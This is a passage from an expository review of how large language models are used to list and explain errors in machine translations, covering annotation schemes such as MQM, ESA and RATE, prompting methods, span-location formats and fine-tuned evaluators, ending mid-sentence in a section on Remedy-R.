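# Error explanations from large language models that evaluate translations, and how reliable they are

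## From a single quality score to a list of errors

Machine translation evaluation means judging how good a computer's translation is. Developers do it to choose between translation systems, and companies that translate in bulk do it to decide which output a person still has to correct. For most of the field's history, the result was a number. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as evaluators. Many researchers now ask these LLM evaluators to list the errors in a translation, including which words are wrong, what kind of mistake each one is, how serious it is and often why it is a mistake. An LLM evaluator usually works on one segment at a time, meaning a sentence or short paragraph with its translation. Its lists follow schemes that researchers first designed for human annotators.

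### What a score leaves out

The oldest automatic metrics still in use count overlapping text. BLEU measures what share of the short word sequences in a machine translation also occur in a reference, a human translation of the same text, and lowers the score of translations that are too short. chrF compares sequences of characters instead of words. Both need very little computation. However, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) point out in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* that a correct translation loses points whenever its wording differs from the reference. For example, "The film was dull" scores low if the reference is "The movie was boring".

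Neural metrics such as COMET avoid much of this problem. COMET is trained on past human ratings. It converts the source, the translation and the reference into numerical representations and uses them to predict the score a human would give. CometKiwi, a related metric, does the same without a reference. Their scores often track human ratings better than word overlap does. However, Almaghout and colleagues note that these metrics do less well on languages and subjects absent from the training data, and that it is hard to tell what a given score is based on.

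In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) give a score of 25% to "I don't speak Spanish!" as a translation of the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano". WMT is the Conference on Machine Translation, whose annual shared tasks supply most of the field's test data. An editor who sees only the 25% knows that the sentence needs work, but not that the speaker should be "we" and the language Italian. Another sentence could get the same score because half of it is missing. A developer who averages thousands of such scores can see that one system does worse than another, but not whether it is mistranslating technical terms, dropping clauses or writing stiff prose, each of which needs a different fix. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Beyond Prompts* that locating errors gives developers and human editors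 something they can act on.

A single score from an LLM doesn't show what is wrong with a translation, so Lu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models*, had models list major and minor errors before scoring. By 2026, the field's main competition had moved error marking to the top of its task list, with score prediction second, and added a new task of finding segments that contain no errors (WMT, 2026).

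### MQM: errors with a category and a severity

Most of these lists are based on Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that came out of two EU projects that ran between 2012 and 2018. MQM is a large catalogue of possible translation errors, from which users pick the ones that suit their purpose. The version that WMT uses goes back to *Experts, Errors, and Context* by Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021). They point out that anyone who scores a translation has already noticed errors in it, at least implicitly. If annotators write those errors down, other people can later compute scores from them, with different weights for different uses.

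An MQM annotator reads the segment in the context of its document and highlights each error. The highlighted stretch of text is the error span. The annotator then gives the span an error category. Freitag and colleagues have five main groups:

- Accuracy covers additions, omissions, mistranslations and text left in the source language.
- Fluency covers grammar, spelling, punctuation, the wrong level of formality and internal inconsistency.
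- Terminology is for terms that are non-standard, out of place or inconsistent.
- Style is for awkward writing.
- Locale convention is for the format of dates, currencies, addresses and the like.

Additional labels cover errors in the source text, errors that fit no other category, and "non-translations", which are segments too garbled for listing separate errors to be useful.

Annotators also give each error a severity, independently of its category. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in a prominent place. With a minor error, the reader notices the error but loses no meaning. A neutral label records the annotator's own preference and carries no penalty. Many versions of MQM have a critical level above major. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because what counts as critical depends on how a translation will be used, and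 a general-purpose test isn't tied to a particular use. That is sensible for ranking systems, but it means that a wrong drug dose and a wrong film title can get the same label.

The score is a weighted count:

penalty = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × minor punctuation errors

For example, a segment with one mistranslated word (major), one awkward phrase and one wrong preposition (both minor), and one quotation mark of the wrong style (minor punctuation) gets a penalty of 5 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 7.1 points. WMT writes this as −7.1, so that higher scores are better.

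Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors by fixing the minor weight at 1, trying major weights from 1 to 10 and resampling their data to see how stable the ranking of translation systems was under each. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and one that could tell systems apart. They set the punctuation weight low because punctuation errors rarely affect meaning and software can easily fix them. But losing a comma that changes the meaning, as in "Let's eat, grandma", counts as a major error.

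Freitag and colleagues also told annotators to mark at most five errors per segment, which capped the penalty at 25, the same as for a non-translation. The rules that WMT (2025) published for its score-prediction task do not cap the penalty, so a long paragraph with six major errors scores −30, below the fixed −25 for an untranslated segment.

A more general problem is that the formula adds up errors without adjusting for the length of the text, so a paragraph twice as long with the same error rate gets twice the penalty. The sum also discards most of what the annotator recorded. For example, five awkward phrases add the same penalty as one reversed meaning. Anyone who keeps only the total is back to a single score, though a better-founded one.

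The 2021 study did a lot to establish MQM. Professional translators using it ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both language pairs, whereas the crowd workers' ratings did not separate the two cleanly. But a different group of professionals who gave only a grade from 0 to 6 also put the human translations first. MQM widened the gap between human and machine translations, but the raters' expertise mattered at least as much as the rating method.

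### ESA and RATE

MQM is slow and needs annotators who know its categories. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a lighter scheme in *Error Span Annotation* (ESA). Annotators mark error spans as minor or major without categorizing them, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. In the guidelines, 0 means no meaning is preserved, 33 means some is, 66 means most is, and 100 means the translation is perfect. Marking errors first is meant to improve the score, because annotators who have just highlighted every problem, and can still see them, should judge the whole segment more carefully. In an English–German trial, annotators took a median of 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM, although different people used the two schemes.

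ESA gives up the breakdown by type of error, which is a loss for developers looking for the cause of a problem. Kocmi and colleagues don't regard it as a real loss, since their goal is evaluation rather than diagnosis, and someone can always classify the marked spans later.

ESA also removes the fixed link between the errors and the score, which can be useful when one mistake leads to several marked errors. In one of the paper's examples, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German with a verb that means to enter data. The wrong verb also forced the wrong auxiliary, so the annotator marked two places for a single mistake. A formula would penalize the mistake twice, but a person can give the segment 70. An ESA score can also be well below perfect when no errors are marked. In the training exercise that every annotator completes, one translation is correct but unnatural,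 and the instructions are to mark nothing and set the score to about 70.

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) instead has annotators give more detail. Its scheme, RATE, has five severity levels, from 1 for a debatable issue that many readers would miss to 5 for a critical error. Its ten categories, plus "other", are grouped into semantic errors, such as mistranslation and omission, and non-semantic errors, such as grammar and style. The annotator comments on every error, then gives two scores from 0 to 100, for accuracy and fluency. The overall RATE score is the sum of the severities.

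If an annotator grades the four errors in the earlier example 4, 3, 2 and 2, the RATE score is 11. To compare with MQM, Popov and colleagues treat levels 4 and 5 as major and levels 2 and 3 as minor, and leave out level 1. The converted score is 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, slightly more than 7.1 because their conversion has no discount for punctuation. The error-marking task in WMT (2026) starts from 100 and subtracts 10 for a major error and 2.5 for a minor one, so the same segment gets 82.5. Because the same errors can produce such different scores, readers need to know the weights to interpret a score.

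| | MQM, as used at WMT | ESA | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Five main groups with subcategories | None | Ten, plus "other" |
| Severity | Major, minor, neutral | Major, minor | 1 to 5 |
| Written comment | Not required | Not required | One per error |
| Score | Computed from the errors | Annotator gives 0–100 | Sum of severities, plus 0–100 for accuracy and for fluency |

RATE scores accuracy and fluency separately, which reveals a difference that a single score would hide. Popov and colleagues had professional linguists annotate English–Russian translations from seven leading systems and one human translator. The two best systems beat the human on accuracy, with 83.7 and 82.4 against 80.8, but the human led on fluency, with 87.1 against 84.1 for the best system. With only one language pair and one human reference, the result is weak evidence about translators in general, but it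 is a fair argument against relying on one overall score.

### Comparing a list with a human's list

Researchers test an LLM evaluator by comparing the error spans it marks with those marked by a human, which are called the gold annotation. Suppose the gold annotation of a text has five errors, and the evaluator marks four spans, three of which match gold errors.

- Precision is the share of the evaluator's marks that are in the gold annotation: 3 out of 4, or 0.75.
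- Recall is the share of the gold errors that the evaluator marked: 3 out of 5, or 0.60.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67.

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so an evaluator can't get a good F1 by marking everything. If it marks twenty spans and catches all five gold errors, recall is 1.0 but precision is only 0.25. An ordinary average would be 0.63, while F1 is 0.40. Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the user. An editor who reads only the highlighted passages needs high recall, because they will miss any unmarked error. Low precision wastes the time of an editor who checks every mark.

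All of this assumes the gold annotation is correct, but human annotators disagree a good deal. They differ in skill, training and leniency, and some questions have no settled answer. Freitag and colleagues mention the phrase "1 inch", which a German translator might keep as an inch, convert exactly or round to a centimetre. They left such cases to the annotators' judgment instead of writing a rule. Annotators can also disagree about severity. In "I don't speak Spanish!", one annotator could mark "I" for "we" as a major error because it changes who is speaking, and another could mark it as minor. If both also mark "Spanish" as a major error and the exclamation mark as a minor punctuation error, the penalty is 10.1 for the first annotator and 6.1 for the second.

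Annotators also miss errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) had annotators review and edit an existing set of MQM marks. The annotations improved, mostly because the annotators found errors missed in the first pass. Time and qualifications seem to matter a lot. The linguists in the RATE study spent a median of more than six minutes on each translated segment and found several times as many errors as WMT's annotators had. A second group, selected under stricter requirements than WMT's, used the ordinary ESA scheme and also found far more errors than WMT's annotators, so RATE alone can't explain the difference. When an LLM evaluator is tested against human annotations, a mark that counts against its precision may therefore be a real error that the human missed.

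### What counts as an explanation

Papers and products use the word "explanation" for the error span, for its category and severity, and for the rationale, a free-text statement of why something is an error or why the translation got its score. The evaluator claims something different with each. An evaluator that marks the span "Spanish" claims only that something is wrong there. The label "mistranslation, major" adds a claim about the type of error and its severity. A rationale might add that *italiano* means Italian, so the translation names the wrong language. It might also falsely say that the speaker is denying being from Spain, even though the span and the label are right.

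Researchers know much more about spans and severities than about rationales, partly because of what the shared tasks collect. The form for WMT's 2026 error-marking task has fields for each error's position and severity, plus an optional category that doesn't affect the result, but no field for a rationale.

The reliability of an explanation also has several aspects, and an evaluator that does well on one may do badly on another. The most studied is agreement with human judgment, meaning whether the evaluator marks the errors a person would mark and labels them similarly. Another is consistency, or whether its verdict stays the same when only irrelevant things change, such as when it is run again or the prompt is reworded. An evaluator can agree fairly well with human annotators on average but mark different words on each run, or it can be perfectly consistent and repeat the same mistake every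 time.

A model's rationale for its verdict is supported if what it claims about the source and the translation is true, and faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to that verdict. For example, an evaluator might give "I don't speak Spanish!" a low score because of the exclamation mark, but correctly write that the translation names the wrong language. That rationale is supported but not faithful. If the evaluator instead misreads a correct translation, marks it down as a result and gives the supposed error as its reason, the rationale is faithful but not supported. An editor can check support by reading the two texts, but faithfulness is much harder to check because the evidence for it lies in how the model reached its answer.

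How far the error list explains the score depends on the scheme. If software computes the score from the list with the MQM formula, the listed errors determine the score, but it is still unclear why the model listed those errors and no others. If the model gives its own score next to the list, as a person does under ESA, the link between the errors and the score also needs testing.

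## Prompting a model to list errors

Getting an error list from an LLM takes a prompt and a short program. The prompt contains instructions, the source text and the translation. The program extracts the errors from the model's text answer, finds each one in the translation and computes a score. The model needs no extra training, but each step can introduce mistakes unrelated to how well the model handles the two languages.

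### From prompt to score: an example

Suppose a German package leaflet contains the sentence "Nehmen Sie zweimal täglich eine halbe Tablette", which means "Take half a tablet twice a day". A translation system turns it into "Take two tablets daily". The English reads well, but a patient who follows it takes two tablets a day instead of one.

A prompt for checking this translation usually has most of these parts:

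- The task, often with a role for the model, such as annotator or professional translator.
- The error categories and severities to use.
- The format of the answer.
- Worked demonstrations, which are other translations with their errors already listed. Researchers call a prompt with demonstrations "few-shot" and one without them "zero-shot".
- The source and the translation. Some prompts add a human reference translation, and those that don't are reference-free.

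A good answer for the tablet sentence would be:

```
{"errors": [{
  "rationale": "The source says half a tablet twice a day,
     which is one tablet a day. The translation says two a day.",
  "span": "two tablets daily",
  "category": "accuracy/mistranslation",
  "severity": "major"
}]}
```

This is JSON, a plain-text format with named fields that software can read. The span covers the whole dosage because correcting only part of it would leave the dose wrong. If an editor changed only "two tablets" to "half a tablet", the patient would get half the prescribed daily amount. The severity is major because the error significantly changes the meaning. Under the MQM weights, one major error subtracts 5 points, so the program gives the translation −5.

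Other answers would be defensible. An evaluator could list "two tablets" as the wrong amount and "daily" as the wrong frequency, giving two major errors and a score of −10. If the scheme has a critical level that deducts 25 points, a doubled dose surely belongs there, and the score would be −25. On the 100-point scale of WMT's 2026 error-marking task, the translation would get 90.

Many prompts leave out the rationale. Where a prompt includes one, its position in the answer could matter, because each word an LLM writes depends on the words before it. The rationale can influence which words the model marks only if it comes before the span, since otherwise it can only justify a choice the model has already made. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) therefore had models write the rationale first, then the span, then the category. Asking for rationales made little difference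 to how well the models' marks matched human ones, but the test used short texts generated from data such as weather forecasts, not translations.

### Three methods from 2023

Three groups developed this procedure in 2023, using models that newer ones have long since surpassed. All three judged their methods largely by system-level accuracy, which is the share of pairs of translation systems in which the evaluator gives the higher average score to the system that human annotators prefer. High accuracy helps developers choose between systems, but it doesn't show that the listed errors are right.

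Lu and colleagues called their method Error Analysis Prompting and tested it on three models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. They used two queries per translation. In the first, the model saw one worked demonstration and listed the major and minor errors in the new translation. In the second, it counted them and returned two numbers. The score was

score = −(w × major errors) − minor errors

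Lu and colleagues chose the weight w that worked best for each model, which was 6 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10 for the two open models. Results varied little as long as w was at least 5. With reference translations, GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed with human annotators on 91.2% of system pairs in WMT's 2022 data when it listed errors, compared with 86.5% when it gave only a score and 85.0% for the best trained metric. On individual segments, listing errors usually worked better than asking for a score, but the best trained metrics did better still.

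The second query was largely unnecessary, since a program that counted the numbered items in GPT-3.5-Turbo's list reached 90.1%. However, making the model list and count in one query cut the accuracy of the two open models from about 85% to about 60%.

Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) introduced AutoMQM in *The Devil is in the Errors*, using Google's PaLM-2 models. They defined major and minor errors in the same words as Lu and colleagues, but their model also gave each error an MQM category. Software computed the score with the MQM weights, and the model never produced a count or a score itself.

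AutoMQM needed demonstrations, because without them the models gave answers that were uninformative or hard to parse. Fernandes and colleagues took the demonstrations from earlier MQM annotations by professionals, which restricted the tests to English–German and Chinese–English, where such annotations were available. They rejected any set of demonstrations with fewer than three errors, a large imbalance between major and minor errors, or errors from only one main category. With references, the larger PaLM-2 model agreed with human annotators on 87.6% of system pairs, slightly more than the 86.4% when it gave only a score. The gain was clearer for individual Chinese–English segments, where the correlation with human scores rose from 0.35 to 0.44.

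Fernandes and colleagues also compared the words the models marked with the human annotation. The PaLM-2 models found more than half of the words in major errors. A model trained to mark wrong words found a quarter or less, although its marks were more precise. PaLM-2 marked too many words. The larger model's spans averaged about five words, compared with about two for human spans.

*GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) avoids the need for annotated examples in every language pair by always using the same three demonstrations, one each for English–German, English–Czech and Chinese–English. For a new pair, the user only fills in the language names and the texts. The method needs no reference translation and takes a single query. With GPT-4, it agreed with human annotators on the ranking of 96.5% of system pairs in WMT's 2023 test. The best trained metric, which had access to references,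 reached 95.2%. Three trained metrics did better than GEMBA-MQM on WMT's combined measure, which also covers individual segments.

The GEMBA-MQM prompt defines a critical error as one that inhibits comprehension, a major error as one that disrupts the flow of the text, and a minor error as one that does neither. Read literally, these definitions could make the tablet error minor, since "Take two tablets daily" is easy to understand. The demonstrations in the prompt help because they label several mistranslations as critical or major. Anyone who adapts the prompt for medical texts should still define severity by the change in meaning.

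The error categories listed in the prompt can also lead the model to mark false errors. An earlier version of the prompt included MQM's locale convention category, and in a test on 15 languages, GPT-3.5-Turbo assigned 32% of all the errors it marked to that category. One of them was the word "Euros" in a correct English translation of a Czech ticket price. After Kocmi and Federmann removed the category, about half of these marks disappeared and the model assigned the rest to other categories. Accuracy improved on their Czech and German data but fell slightly across all 15 languages, so it isn't clear that the shorter list is better in general.

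Kocmi and Federmann also warned about depending on a closed model. Outsiders don't know what GPT-4's training data contained, so it may have included any public test set. OpenAI can change or withdraw the model, after which nobody can repeat the measurement. Kocmi and Federmann advised caution about using GEMBA-MQM in academic work to show that one method beats another, and called for more research on openly available models. The same concerns apply to later studies that use closed models.

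### Reading the answer

The methods of 2023 produced loosely formatted lists, but JSON has since become common. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, GPT-5.2 and three other models return their MQM annotations as JSON. The basic prompt in *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) forbids any text outside the JSON and requires an empty list if the translation has no errors. Without such a rule, a program may be unable to tell a perfect translation from a failed answer.

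Models don't always return errors in the requested format. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026), in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, could parse about 90% of the answers from GPT-4o and LLaMA 3 but only 70% of those from GPT-4 Turbo. A sentence of commentary next to the JSON can make an answer unreadable. Yeom, Ryu and colleagues (2025) had this problem when they used GEMBA-MQM as a baseline in *Tagged Span Annotation for Detecting Translation Errors in Reasoning LLMs*. Its F1 for marking errors, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 2.7 with the original prompt and 16.5 with a prompt that required strict JSON and banned explanations. A careless evaluator could therefore mistake a formatting problem for an inability to find errors.

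Developers can also use constrained decoding to force a model to follow the format. An LLM writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the software blocks every token that would break the required structure. Almaghout and colleagues used this technique in a study at Apple that compared four models, and still got some unusable answers. They excluded every segment for which at least one model had failed, which removed between 1.1% and 7.3% of the segments, depending on the dataset. This keeps the comparison between models fair, but it could make all of them look better than they are if difficult texts cause the failures.

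Enforcing an output format can also make the error list less accurate. In *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) found that enforcing a fixed JSON structure on Gemma 4, an open model from Google, lowered its F1 on translation errors from 13.1 to 11.4 in one setup. Their explanation is that models sometimes work through the problem in writing before they give the list, and a strict format prevents this. Reasoning models avoid this conflict because they work through the problem in a separate text first, and the constraint applies only to the final answer.

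### Finding the marked words

A program needs to know exactly which characters an error covers, both to highlight them for an editor and to compare them with a human's marks. But as Semin and colleagues point out, a generative model has no built-in way to point at part of its input. It can only write more text. Researchers use three formats to turn that text into a location:

| Format | What the model writes for the tablet error | How software finds the span |
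|---|---|---|
| Character positions | start 5, end 21 | Counts characters from 0 |
| Quoted text | two tablets daily | Searches the translation for these words |
| Inline tags | `Take <v0>two tablets daily</v0>` | Reads off where the tags are |

Character positions are compact and unambiguous, but models are bad at producing them. Almaghout and colleagues asked their four models for both the position and the text of every span. For every model, under both MQM and ESA, the positions did not match the quoted text for at least 80% of spans, so they searched for the quoted text instead and used the first match. If the prompt had asked for positions alone, most spans would have been marked in the wrong place, and the models would have looked much worse at finding errors than they were.

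The mismatch probably occurs because LLMs process tokens, not characters. To work out where "two" begins, a model has to know how many characters each earlier token contains and add them up. Semin and colleagues call the resulting numbers "informed guesses". In one of their Czech examples, the marked span began and ended mid-word. They also tried printing the character position before every word, so that the model only had to copy a number. On translation errors, this raised Gemma 4's F1 from 7.9 to 9.8, still well below the 14.2 it reached with inline tags. The added numbers may make the text harder for the model to process.

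Quoting removes the need to count, but the model then has to copy exactly, and LLMs tend to correct text as they copy it. A model that notices the misspelling "tabelts" may quote it as "tablets", and the program will find no match. Repeated words also cause problems. Suppose a translation says "Take one tablet in the morning and one tablet at night", and the night dose should be two. If the model quotes only "one tablet", a search for the first match highlights the morning dose, which is correct. Some researchers have the model also state which occurrence it means, but then it has to count again. Semin and colleagues found no clear benefit from this for translations, where most marked spans occur only once.

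Semin and colleagues developed LogitMatch to prevent copying mistakes. When the model begins a quotation, software allows only tokens that occur in the translation. The model can then either continue with the text that follows in the translation or close the quotation, so every quotation is a real passage. Gemma 4 scored 13.1 with LogitMatch, close to its result with tags. The method requires control over how the model selects each token, so it suits models that people run themselves.

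Yeom and colleagues had already chosen inline tags for their method, Tagged Span Annotation. The model copies the whole translation, puts a numbered pair of tags around each error, and then lists the severity and category for each number. They ran the method with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on almost 40,000 segments that WMT's 2024 systems had translated from English into six languages. The average F1 was 27.05. xCOMET-XXL, a model trained to mark errors, averaged 17.30, even though it also had reference translations. However, xCOMET-XXL did better on Icelandic, with 35.5 against 32.1.

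To see how much the format contributed, Yeom and colleagues kept the rest of the prompt the same and changed only how the model reported each span. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | Quoted text | Character positions | Inline tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 27.1 |
| o4-mini | 17.4 | 18.1 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.2 | 13.5 | 20.0 |

Tags clearly helped the two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, did slightly better with quoted text. Yeom and colleagues suggest that tagging splits the work into two steps, finding the errors and then grading them, and that reasoning models make better use of this split, but they did not test that explanation separately.

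The table also suggests that positions may be less of a problem for models that reason at length than the 80% mismatch implies. The reasoning models did slightly better with positions than with quotations, while GPT-4.1 did far worse with positions. Semin and colleagues observed that a reasoning model can number the characters one by one before it answers, and Almaghout and colleagues had turned reasoning off or down for three of their four models. Tags still worked better than positions for all three models in the table.

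Tags cost more than quoted text because the model has to write out the whole translation, even if it contains no errors. Yeom and colleagues estimated that o3 cost about $3.50 per 1,000 segments at September 2025 prices. A company with long documents and few errors might therefore prefer quoted text.

### Recording what is missing

An omission leaves nothing in the translation to mark. If the system had translated the tablet sentence as "Take half a tablet", every word would be correct, but "twice a day" would be missing. Developers use several conventions for handling omissions.

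In GEMBA-MQM, the model quotes the missing words from the source, here "zweimal täglich". Human MQM annotators can similarly highlight a passage in the source. The quotation has to be identified as source text, or the program will search for it in the translation, not find it, and may discard a real error as a copying mistake. The MQM prompt that Almaghout and colleagues used has a separate field for this. In their ESA prompt, the model writes "missing" instead of a position, which records that something is absent but not what or where.

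Tagged Span Annotation marks an omission with an empty pair of tags where the missing words belong, as in `Take half a tablet<v0></v0>`. Yeom and colleagues adapted the GEMBA-MQM demonstrations to this format, which allows a comparison of the two conventions on the same sentence. In one demonstration, a German translation mentions getting permission but omits that it must come from the account holder. The GEMBA-MQM version quotes "the account holder", and the tagged version has empty tags after the German word for "permission". The quotation shows an editor what to add and the tags show where, and it would be easy to prompt a model for both.

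Models may also overlook omissions. GPT-4o reported none in the zero-shot tests by Wang and colleagues, and started reporting them only after they added omission as a separate category, with a demonstration. Kasner and colleagues consider span marking poorly suited to omissions and recommend combining it with another form of evaluation. Test results can hide the problem, because the WMT scoring program that Yeom and colleagues used does not count errors recorded as missing. The F1 of 27 for o3 therefore does not measure how well it finds omitted text.

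### From the list to a score

The MQM formula determines the score once the errors are listed, but an ESA-style prompt lets the model choose from a wide range of scores. The instructions that Almaghout and colleagues adapted for ESA allow any score from 6 to 66 for a translation that contains major errors or misses significant parts of the meaning. Two models could therefore list the same errors in the tablet sentence and give it scores 60 points apart.

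Developers can also make the score more lenient. In zero-shot tests on Chinese–English translation, GPT-4o marked 3.3 errors per segment, while human annotators marked 1.6. Wang and colleagues then had it grade each error from 1 to 5 rather than as major or minor. They treated grades 4 and 5 as major and grade 3 as minor, and ignored the rest. Compared with counting grades 1 to 3 as minor, this removed almost half the errors, but the correlation with human scores rose only from 0.49 to 0.50. Most of the discarded errors evidently had little influence on the score, although an editor would have had to read them all.

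The MQM formula also ignores where the errors are. A model that marks one major error in the wrong place gets the same −5 as a model that marks it in the right place. In the zero-shot tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's error spans matched the human ones best of the three models (F1 of 36), but its scores had the weakest correlation with human scores (0.38). LLaMA 3 had the worst spans (F1 of 30) but a correlation of 0.49. The three models were not scored on exactly the same segments, because each gave unparsable answers for different ones, so small differences mean little. Still, a good score can come from a list that points at the wrong words, so anyone who plans to show the marks to an editor needs to test them separately from the scores.

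## Models trained to mark errors or write rationales

Developers can also train a model for the task instead of prompting a general one. They usually fine-tune an existing model, which means continuing its training on translations paired with the desired answers. The results depend heavily on the source of those answers. Some developers use error marks by professional annotators, others use explanations written by GPT-4, and one recent model was trained only on human scores.

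### xCOMET: a label for every token

Like COMET, xCOMET (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) makes predictions instead of writing text. It predicts a quality score for the segment and labels every token in the translation as OK or as a minor, major or critical error. Software then joins neighbouring tokens with error labels into a span and gives the span the most serious of their labels.

xCOMET attaches each label to a particular token, so it avoids the copying and counting mistakes of prompted models. But it gives no category or reason for an error, and it has no token to label when words are missing from the translation. It can also split one error into several spans. If it labels "two" and "daily" as errors in "Take two tablets daily" but labels "tablets" as OK, one wrong dose counts as two errors.

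xCOMET also computes a score from the spans, using the MQM weights for minor and major errors and a penalty of 10 for critical ones:

span score = (25 − penalty) / 25, or 0 if the penalty is above 25

A translation with one critical error gets a span score of 0.6. When a reference is available, the span score makes up 2/9 of the final score. The rest comes from three direct predictions, one based on the source, one on the reference and one on both. The marked errors therefore don't fully determine the final score, but the two usually agree. The larger version's direct predictions had correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 with its span scores, although training didn't explicitly force them to match.

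Guerreiro and colleagues trained xCOMET in three stages. The first used about a million human ratings in 36 language pairs to teach it to predict scores, and the second used 176,000 MQM samples in 14 pairs to teach it to label tokens. The last stage used about 25,000 high-quality MQM samples and again put most of the weight on predicting scores. Critical errors are rare in human annotations, so the training data also included artificial ones, such as translations replaced by unrelated sentences.

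On news translations from WMT's 2022 data, xCOMET's error spans matched human ones slightly better than a prompted GPT-4's did. Guerreiro and colleagues also inserted errors into clean English translations of Chinese texts. The larger version of xCOMET marked no errors in only 0.2% of the translations with a negation error and 2.9% of those with a changed number. It missed 17% of the cases in which software had replaced some words with others. Real errors may be harder to find, because these translations were otherwise clean and xCOMET was trained on similar artificial errors.

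### GemSpanEval and CompactQE: generating the error list

In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to generate a written list of translation errors. The resulting model, GemSpanEval, returns JSON with the quoted text, severity and category of each error, and quotes the source if something is missing from the translation. Its training data were MQM annotations that WMT had collected since 2020. Each example appeared once with a reference and once without, so the model can evaluate translations with or without one.

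In WMT's 2024 English–German data, 21% of the error spans were words that occurred more than once, so GemSpanEval was trained to quote the surrounding words as well to show which occurrence was wrong. If the night dose were wrong in "Take one tablet in the morning and one tablet at night", it would give "one tablet" as the error and "and one tablet at" as the context, which occurs only once. Juraska and colleagues built these contexts by adding a word on each side until the passage was unique, or one character at a time for Chinese and Japanese. The change raised F1 by only 0.08 points on a 100-point scale, because repeated spans are short and the measure counts characters. An editor would benefit more, since even a short highlight is misleading if it marks the morning dose instead of the night dose.

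GemSpanEval and the larger version of xCOMET had about the same average F1. On Japanese–Chinese, however, Gemma 3 scored higher without fine-tuning (28.4) than with it (25.3). Juraska and colleagues suspect this is because annotators' habits differ between years and languages. A model trained on one group's annotations may do worse when another group supplies the gold annotation.

Fine-tuning can still help a lot. Hrabal, Glembek and colleagues (2025) report in *CUNI and Phrase at WMT25 MT Evaluation Task* that GPT-4o-mini's F1 rose from 18 to 27 after fine-tuning on about 100,000 segments of internal data from Phrase, a translation software company. The test used public MQM data, so the improvement carried over to annotations from outside the company.

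*CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, 2026) involves no fine-tuning, but it serves a similar purpose for organizations that want to run an evaluator on their own computers. It uses prompts with three open models of 9 to 30 billion parameters, small enough to run on consumer graphics cards. Without using a reference translation, the model lists the errors with a suggested correction for each, gives a score from 0 to 100 and writes a corrected translation, all in a single answer. Software then deletes errors whose quoted text isn't in the translation and keeps only the most severe version of any error listed more than once. This removed 37% to 50% of the errors listed by Qwen3, one of the three models, depending on the language pair.

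CompactQE works well for comparing translation systems. Guttmann and colleagues measured this with soft pairwise accuracy, a system-level accuracy measure that accounts for how clear the difference between two systems is. Qwen3 scored 0.83 and Gemma 3 scored 0.82. MetricX-25, which Juraska and colleagues had fine-tuned to predict scores, reached 0.71, and Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.87. On individual segments, however, the small models did clearly worse than trained metrics, and their error spans seldom matched human ones.

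### Learning to write rationales

MQM and ESA annotators don't have to explain their marks, so there are few human rationales to learn from. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *INSTRUCTSCORE*, had GPT-4 write them. They gave it a correct sentence and specified the number, types and severities of errors to introduce. GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase to serve as the reference and a faulty version to serve as the translation, and explained each error. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on 10,000 such examples. The resulting model, InstructScore, reads a translation and a reference but not the source. It returns the type, location and severity of up to five errors, with a rationale for each, and software computes the score.

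Synthetic data can teach a model mistakes. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the prompt called for a grammar error, but GPT-4 changed a phrase about overwhelming the reader into one about boring the reader. It kept the label "grammar" while explaining that the meaning had changed. A model trained on such examples could learn to give the right reason with the wrong category.

Xu and colleagues tried to correct problems of this kind with a second round of training. InstructScore wrote several reports on each translation in a set of real machine translations, and GPT-4 checked the reports for ten kinds of failure, such as quoting words that weren't in the translation. The researchers then trained InstructScore on the best reports. Human raters judged 88% of the fields in its reports correct, up from 77%. But the correlation between its scores and human scores stayed at 0.40, so it didn't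 reflect the improvement in the reports. COMET, which was trained on human ratings, reached 0.43.

xTower, which Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2024) present in *xTower*, leaves the search for errors to another model. It receives the source, the translation and a set of error spans, usually from xCOMET, then explains the errors and writes a corrected translation. It is based on Tower, an LLM specialized in translation, and learned from explanations that GPT-4 had written for xCOMET's spans. Human evaluators found its explanations helpful, and its corrections improved translations, especially when the spans were accurate. That dependence is also a risk, because xTower may write a plausible explanation for a correct phrase that xCOMET marked by mistake. The corrections can also make a good translation worse, so Treviso and colleagues propose choosing between the original and the corrected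 version for each segment.

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Remedy-R*, used neither GPT-4's explanations nor error spans. They trained Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. During training, Remedy-R read a source text, a reference and two translations. It wrote an analysis of each translation's accuracy, fluency and completeness, then gave each a score from 0 to 100. The reward depended only on the scores:

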